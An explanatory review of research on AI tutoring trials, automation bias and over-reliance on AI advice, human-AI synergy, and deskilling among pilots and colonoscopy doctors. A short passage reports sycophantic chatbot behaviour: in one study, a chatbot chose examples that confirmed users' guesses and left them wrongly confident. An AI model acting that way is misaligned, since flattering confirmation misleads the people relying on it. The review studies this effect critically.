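AI tutoring has raised unaided scores in several trials, but the size of the gain depends heavily on what the comparison group did. The Hechinger Report describes a trial at Harvard in autumn 2023 in which fewer than 200 introductory physics students learned a topic either in their usual class or in their dorm with a tutor powered by ChatGPT. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues gave secondary-school students six weeks of teacher-guided, after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot. A study in Ghana also found gains from maths sessions with an AI tutor on top of ordinary lessons.

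Other trials kept a human tutor involved. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools, in which human tutors supervised a tutoring model as it drafted messages to students. Another system, Tutor CoPilot, suggests replies to human tutors as they teach. Tutors who used it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) reports that pass rates rose by nine percentage points among students whose tutors had little experience, and by less among those with experienced tutors.

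The closest comparison is in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026). More than 6,000 pupils aged about 11 to 14 in Tennessee used a maths platform with videos and practice problems. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor that took them through a problem in steps when they made a mistake. The other pupils saw a worked solution instead. The researchers separately chose half of all pupils to follow a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. They expected the tutor to help most under this rule, because a pupil who copied one answer would still have to solve the next problem.

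| Trial | AI group | Comparison group | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | AI tutor in the dorm | Usual class on the same topic | More than twice the learning, in less time |
| Nigeria | After-school sessions with AI and a teacher | No extra sessions | English scores 0.23 standard deviations higher |
| LearnLM | AI tutor with human supervision | Human tutors alone | 66.2% against 60.7% on new problems |
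| Tennessee, with mastery rule | AI tutor on a maths platform | Same platform with worked solutions | About 3 points higher a week later |

The Nigerian trial had no group that got the teacher and the extra hours of English without the AI, so its result combines the effects of all three. The Harvard trial compared two ways of teaching a topic, so extra lessons don't explain its result, but students at home could also go at their own pace. In Tennessee, both groups had the same material and class period, and the gain was only marginally significant. The trials also differ in students' age, subject and length, so the comparison group is unlikely to be the only reason their results vary.

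The Tennessee gain is small but believable, because it appeared on the material pupils had practised and not on a topic they hadn't. It was also roughly as large as the benefit of practising that material compared with not practising it. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer problems, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. Without the AI, the mastery rule greatly increased the number of pupils who got three problems in a row right, but it didn't improve scores a week later. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that some pupils reached the threshold by guessing or by repeating similar problems.

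The results of two further studies warrant more caution. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study. The control group watched unrelated videos, so any advantage over it includes the benefit of studying for the exam at all. The researchers also excluded incomplete and low-effort sessions, which could bias the comparison if one kind of tutoring made more students give up. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils improved more at written science answers with an AI platform than with their usual revision. The platform's maker paid for the evaluation, the pupils' own teachers entered the scores, and some pupils dropped out.

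### An ordinary chatbot that helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more when they had unrestricted access to AI, which suggests that handing over answers is not always harmful. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the students could use any AI tool. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others. On a surprise test a week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead.

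Some students broke the rules during the first test, and students who had been allowed AI did so more often. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the first gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, but the interval for that gain runs from just below zero to about 8 points. The AI group's unaided essays a week later were also rated slightly higher, but that interval also just includes zero.

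Several differences might explain why ordinary chat helped in Middlebury but did harm in Turkey. The Middlebury students had to learn facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain, whereas the Turkish students had to practise solving problems. Nearly everyone in Middlebury used most of the 35 minutes, so AI did not shorten their study as it did for Barcaui's business students. They spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. They also earned lottery tickets for correct test answers, which gave them a reason to learn.

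A research assistant judged from the chat logs that 61% of those who used AI had only worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. Another 27% had also let it do some of the work, and 9% had only used it to do the work for them. This last group's essays got by far the highest ratings at first, but the advantage was gone a week later. The group had only about half a dozen people, who had chosen for themselves how to use the chatbot.

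Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that randomly varied how people used the same AI tool, for example by having it withhold answers or requiring students to take notes. In four of them, later scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of those four, Gallegos found that guidance on using a course's AI assistant raised exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and the chance of passing by 12 percentage points. In one of the other two, written guidance stopped some students pasting questions into the chatbot but did not raise exam scores.

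Most of these gains are measured against ordinary AI use. The Turkish trial, one of the four successes, found a gain of 0.18, but its hint group only matched students who had no AI. A school deciding whether to restrict a chatbot its students already use needs the comparison with ordinary use, while a school deciding whether to introduce one needs the comparison with no AI.

The OECD concludes that general-purpose chatbots improve students' work without necessarily improving their learning, and that tools built for teaching tend to bring lasting gains. It recommends that students develop skills first without AI, then with educational tools, and only then with general-purpose ones. The trials support the conclusion that better work done with AI doesn't necessarily mean more learning. They give less support to dividing the two kinds of tool sharply, because ordinary ChatGPT helped in Middlebury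 and the purpose-built tutor in Turkey produced no gain. The OECD's editorial cites the 17% loss in Turkey without making clear that it applied only to the ordinary chat.

Averages across many studies are more favourable to AI than the Turkish result. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments other than their own and found a mean gain of 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.29). Hardman's *The "Cognitive Offloading" Paradox* reports that Xu and colleagues combined 35 studies and found an average effect of 0.75 when AI was available and about half that, 0.37, when it was not.

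### Whether people choose the more demanding version

A tutor that withholds answers helps students only if they keep using it. In the Turkish trial, the laptops opened onto the tutor, and a teacher and an assistant made sure that nobody visited other sites, but a student at home can open another tab and ask an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI and Google both offer learning modes that ask questions and give hints, but in late 2025 *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that nobody had systematically tested them in live classrooms. Companies have little reason to make these modes hard to leave if users prefer direct answers, much as people tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them.

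The best direct evidence on this choice comes from Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*. They gave 885 programming students an assistant with restrictions they could switch off. Half did so at least once over three problems, and 14% did so on all three. The result is less gloomy than the objection would lead us to expect, though students who kept the restrictions on might have got answers from another chatbot. Switching them off also doesn't always mean skipping the work, because a student who struggles with hints for half an hour before looking at the solution has still had the practice.

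*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey with a similar split, in which 54% of science and engineering students used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. The true share taking shortcuts may be higher. In Middlebury, 17% of students with access to AI said they had used it to draft text, but according to the logs, 29% had.

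People's choices also depend on how easy it is to get a full answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* required people to ask for one explicitly, and 39% of those who had the assistant without feedback or points ever did. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 61% mostly asked for answers. The two studies also differed in their participants and in what they told them about the test, so having to ask explicitly is just one possible reason for the gap. If it matters as much as these figures suggest, a company could reduce answer-seeking without forbidding anything. Stricter designs that withhold answers can discourage weaker students, who may have the most to gain from a tutor.

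Competition between products is unlikely to solve the problem, because learners are poor judges of what they have learned. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chat did not think they had learned less, and those who got hints wrongly believed they had done better in the exam. In Middlebury, students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was about right, so students may correct some of these beliefs with experience. The feedback on fractions changed what people asked for but did not detectably improve their predictions of their own scores.

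Schools can get round part of this objection by choosing the tool, blocking others during lessons and examining students without AI. They can also set tasks where copying one answer doesn't get a pupil any further, as the mastery rule in Tennessee does. Nobody sets such rules for most adults. A woman who asks an assistant to write a reply to her brother's angry message is not trying to practise answering him. An assistant that first asked her what he might be upset about would seem slower and less helpful than one that just wrote the reply.

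## Experiments on following wrong advice

The trials described so far tested people after the AI was taken away. In other experiments, researchers measure over-reliance by letting people keep using the AI, making some of its answers wrong, and counting how often people accept the wrong ones.

Researchers usually plant errors in the AI's advice, because a good system makes too few to study. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees might have given that answer anyway, so researchers need a control group without AI to find out how many errors the advice caused.

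### When following the AI makes sense

Suppose a claims handler has to decide whether each of 100 insurance claims is valid. An AI gets 90 right, and she would get 80 right alone. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she will be right on 8 of the 10 claims it gets wrong, and wrong on 18 of the 90 it gets right. She and the AI will therefore disagree on 26 claims, and the AI will be right on 18 of them.

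| What she does | AI errors she corrects | Right answers she overturns | Claims decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Always follows it | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Checks it well | 4 | 3 | 91 |
| Checks it badly | 1 | 3 | 88 |

Each total is 90, plus the AI errors she corrects, minus the correct AI answers she overturns. If she knows only that she and the AI disagree, she should follow the AI, because it is right in 69% of those cases. She will then decide ten more claims correctly than she would alone, although she will also accept all ten of the AI's errors, which looks like severe over-reliance.

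Checking improves on this only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules the AI. The good checker is right in four of the seven cases where she overrules it, and the bad checker in one of four.

She therefore needs skill of her own to do better than the AI. If her unaided accuracy fell to 60%, the AI would be right in 36 of their 42 disagreements, so she would have more reason to defer and fewer chances to correct it. A better AI also makes checking harder to justify. If it got 99 claims right, and the good checker still overturned the same shares of its wrong and right answers, she would finish with about 96 right. Her firm might still want her to check if wrongly refusing a claim did far more damage than wrongly paying one.

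### From cockpits to X-rays

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid noticed 97% of the events that mattered, while students whose aid failed to flag those events noticed 59% of them. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

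In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. In experiments on running industrial plants, seeing automation fail helped somewhat. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely.

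Medical researchers later ran similar experiments with scans. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

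These falls are large, but they compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each fall is the loss of the help that right advice would have given. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline. Warnings may not be enough to prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The same review mentions an AI assistant that improved pathologists' overall performance but misled them on hard cases.

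Chatbots can mislead doctors too, even those trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Doctors offered advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those offered advice without them. Every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

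*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign of doctors copying a chatbot. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. This is somewhat reassuring about everyday use, but nobody planted errors in the trial, so it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with bad advice.

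### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They reserve "cognitive offloading" for cases where people keep thinking about the task.

They used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

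In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each problem, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the problems. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77 out of 100 in the group with the chatbot and 65 in the group without it. Confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who happened to be given more wrong answers by the chatbot.

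A third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether people would be more careful if accuracy mattered. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they were right. Everyone also did one problem without the chatbot. The table shows the percentage of problems that people solved, including problems where they had the chatbot but didn't consult it.

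| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The 80% acceptance rate overstates the harm, because people working alone got more than half the problems wrong, and many of them presumably chose the same tempting answer. The wrong advice lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points, which is still a large loss.

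However, right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt. People with the chatbot solved about 51% of the problems on average, compared with 46% for people without it, even though half of its answers were wrong. If people had treated a less reliable chatbot in the same way, they would still have solved more problems than people without one, as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

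People given a reward and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. Shaw and Nave conclude that reward and feedback reduced cognitive surrender. But the group given them also scored 22 points higher on the problem without the chatbot, and wrong advice lowered their score by 19 points from that baseline, compared with 12 points for the other group. The difference between these drops could be due to chance, since each baseline comes from one problem per person. Still, the experiment gives no sign that trying harder made wrong advice less damaging. People who would have solved the problem themselves had more to lose by consulting the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback.

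The second experiment had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71% of problems when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong.

Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, but they didn't observe how much anyone scrutinised the answer, so some people may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing rather than just copying the number. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors, and people who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, Shaw says that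 deferring to AI is not always irrational and that logic puzzles don't fully represent how people use it.

### Saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer, which is sometimes the best response. They deliberately chose an AI model that got almost all of these questions wrong.

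In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% while raising average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Results were similar when the advice appeared on screen without people asking for it, as AI summaries do above search results. In that case, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

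Money made a modest difference. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 2% otherwise. They also consulted the AI less often. Marcoccia and colleagues found no evidence for their prediction that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining.

With those payments, answering makes sense whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Someone who has usually found chatbots reliable about films might reasonably expect better odds. The newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried were often right about all but the hardest question. The experiments therefore show how readily people transfer trust to a system that doesn't deserve it, not that people have lost the ability to recognise their own ignorance.

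Advice can also mislead without containing a false statement. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to find a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel encouraged, though that set fits both the guess and the actual rule.

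The problem is how the chatbot picks its examples. Suppose one in twenty sets of even numbers goes up by two. If the chatbot picked at random from everything the true rule allows, 8-10-12 would be good evidence for the narrower guess, and someone who had thought the two rules equally likely should become about 95% sure of it. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it matched her guess, it is no evidence for that guess. If she assumes the examples are random, she will become wrongly confident even if she otherwise reasons perfectly.

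The results fit this account. Of the people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions on which examples to give. The ordinary chatbot also raised confidence about as much as one that the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses. Checking each of the chatbot's statements for errors would not have helped its users, who needed examples that could prove their guesses wrong.

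### Whether people and AI do better together

If people could reliably tell good advice from bad, a person with AI would do better than either the person or the AI alone, which researchers call synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for synergy in 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' $g$ (Cohen's $d$ corrected for small samples), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

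The result depended heavily on who was better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One study that used the same set-up for several tasks illustrates the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

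The people judging reviews did little better than guessing, and they overruled the AI when it was right. Those judging birds knew enough to correct it. Vaccaro and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and it fits the claims handler example.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The earlier analysis put that shortfall at 0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the two estimates don't show that the problem has got worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for and read the papers, and the researchers checked their work on just 30 papers at each stage.

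"The better of the two" is a demanding standard. The researchers identify the better performer from the results of the same experiment, so luck can make it look better than it is, and an employer often can't know in advance which one it will be. But falling short of the standard has practical consequences, and over-reliance is not the only cause. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors GPT-4 to help with written cases. It hardly improved their scores, although the model alone scored considerably higher than they did. The doctors seem to have made too little use of good advice.

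*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that most of the experiments in the first meta-analysis gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. In its reanalysis, studies in which participants were told after each case whether they had been right came closer to synergy. This fits the effect of reward and feedback on Shaw and Nave's participants. It also suggests that the averages may underestimate how well people do with a system they have used for years, provided they find out when it was wrong. They may find out about only some of its errors. A claims handler, for example, may hear about the claims she wrongly refused, because customers complain, but rarely about those she wrongly paid.

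### Remedies and their costs

Designers have often tried adding explanations. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. The newer meta-analysis linked them to larger improvements over people working alone, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. These findings are compatible because, if the AI is usually right, following it more often raises people's average score even if they also accept more of its errors.

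An experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in 2025 supports this reading. Their 308 participants relied more on a chatbot's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot provided links to sources. However, following links takes time, and many people use a chatbot to save time.

Showing users the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. Displaying its confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, with 404 people, answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" led people to agree with the AI less often and to be right more often. The benefit depends on whether the warnings appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. If general warnings led the claims handler to correct six errors but overturn nine right answers, she would finish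 with 87 right answers, three fewer than if she had accepted everything the AI said.

Another approach is to make people answer before they see the advice. In a 2021 study of 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think first, such as delaying the advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

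Answering first doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's interpretation and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, wrong advice reduced accuracy by 9.6 points. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, but answering first may not be the reason, because the tasks differed and no group in the X-ray study saw the advice first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms before seeing the AI's assessment. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Gaining confidence this way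 is risky if the AI and the trainee have made the same mistake.

People can also divide the work with the AI, so that each does the part it is better at. *AutoAnalysis* found more synergy in experiments that did this, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. With this arrangement, people don't have to judge every piece of advice, but they get no practice at the AI's part of the work.

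### Accepting an error is not losing a skill

None of these experiments shows that people have lost an ability. The radiologists did well with right suggestions and badly with wrong ones in the same experiment, and their skill can't have changed from one image to the next. In Shaw and Nave's second and third experiments, people without time pressure, reward or feedback solved 47% and 42% of the problems they had to do without the chatbot, about the same as the 46% solved by people in the first experiment who never had it. Reward and feedback also got people to reject twice as many wrong answers, so probably many of the people who accepted wrong answers could have done better.

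Repeated acceptance could still lead to a loss of skill, because people who stop checking get less practice at it. Over several years, the claims handler might go from correcting four of the AI's errors to correcting one. But she might also correct fewer because she was busier or had come to trust the system. To find out whether she had lost skill, researchers would have to test her without AI before and after those years.

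## Skill loss among pilots and doctors

Few employers run such tests on experienced staff. Airlines come closest, because pilots regularly fly in simulators and autopilots have handled most of their flying for decades. In medicine the best records come from colonoscopy, where researchers can count what doctors find with and without AI.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can worsen the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the process and take over when something goes wrong, which is when running the plant takes more skill than usual. But an operator who has only watched for years is out of practice. The more reliable the automation, the less practice she gets, so Bainbridge thought the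 best systems might need the most spending on training. She also warned that later operators would lack the manual experience that the first operators of automated plants had.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which skills pilots keep when they fly with automation. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely did so. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks. The researchers had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so they inferred the loss from what trained pilots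 should be able to do.

Manual flying skills can suffer too. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, without the display that shows where to steer. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This is compatible with Casner's result, since a pilot can fly adequately but less precisely than a colleague who lands several times a day. But long-haul pilots would make few landings even without an autopilot, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from automation.

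People often cite the crash of Air France flight 447 as proof that automation erodes flying skill. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

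French investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew had not connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for dealing with it. They blamed this on several factors, including shock, unclear displays and a lack of training. The co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The investigators did not list the loss of a skill the pilots once had. The crash therefore looks more like never-skilling than deskilling, since autopilots normally do the flying at that height and ordinary flights give pilots little chance to learn to do it by hand.

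Accountants provide a clearer case of deskilling, because there is little doubt that they once knew how to do the work. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their thinking skills had faded, as pilots' had.

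### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski. The AI marked possible growths on the screen as the doctor worked. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in screening.

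The researchers reviewed records from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022, roughly three months before and after the introduction of AI. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies with AI available at each centre, to allow time for doctors to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
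|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% on days without AI. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The rate fell at all four centres.

Doctors found the most dangerous growths about as often as before. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and cancers in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a loss of skill, but they give no sign that the doctors had begun to miss such growths.

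### Other explanations for the fall

Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI was introduced, so the two groups may have differed. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which would lower the detection rate. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in the detection rate.

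Their figures also show that age alone could not have caused the drop. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. To lower the overall rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, far more than a three-year change in the median age suggests. Unrecorded differences between the patients are harder to rule out, because the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients before and 40% after.

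A bigger problem is that Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas than those seen promptly. The doctors may also have worked faster, and the records did not include how long they spent looking. However, these figures cover only diagnostic examinations, and because screening had stopped, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

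The results on days with AI make these explanations more plausible. In a randomised trial, the same system had raised detection by about 20% relative to unaided work. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the system should have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but the rate with AI was only 25.3%. Doctors who had only become dependent on the system should still have done well when they had it. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were doing worse both with and without AI, or the system helped much less in these clinics than in the trial.

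Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. These trials usually find that AI raises detection, by an average of 8 percentage points across 20 of them, but that gain is overstated if doctors in the trials did worse than usual when they had to work without AI. In Poland, after AI was introduced, detection was 3 points higher on days with AI than on days without it, but both rates were lower than before anyone had AI.

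The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start fell furthest. Doctors who have had an unusually good three months tend to do less well in the next three, with or without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at those centres. It would explain the overall fall only if the combined results of all 19 doctors had been unusually good by chance that autumn.

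Even if AI caused the whole fall, doctors with decades of experience probably did not forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months, during which they did nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the system was off. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths. Doctors who carried that habit over to days without AI would miss growths they could still have recognised. Their unaided performance would then fall with little or no lasting loss of skill, though a missed adenoma would harm the patient just as much.

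### Replies from other doctors

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may have shifted their skill to other tasks instead of losing it. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilots, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the remaining human skills lapse. The argument would be stronger if the study had found that doctors improved at these other tasks, but it didn't measure them.

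Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suspect that the study understates the loss because its detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see and can also become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues agree that the effect might be larger for these lesions. Their reply to the letters is much more cautious than most of the headlines about the study. In it, they describe the study as a source of hypotheses and say the field now needs trials to find out whether the effect is real.

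### Later studies of endoscopists

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after their clinics took it away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory test.

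| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found almost no change in these doctors' rate from the first phase to the last. The unadjusted rate was higher in the last phase, but patients in that phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. The experienced doctors showed no clear change at any point. The interval for their final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, so a loss slightly smaller than the one found in Poland remains possible.

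The most important difference between the two studies may be that the Polish doctors who worked without AI were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary and disappear once people stop expecting help. This fits with a lapse of attention, but the Norwegian results don't show a loss that then disappeared. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from AI, and may never have relied on it enough to be harmed.

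The Norwegian trial also had no group that went without AI throughout. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had been in the study for nearly two years on average, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them did very few examinations at the end, in one case only 14. The trial didn't count small polyps, so it could have missed a loss of skill in finding only those.

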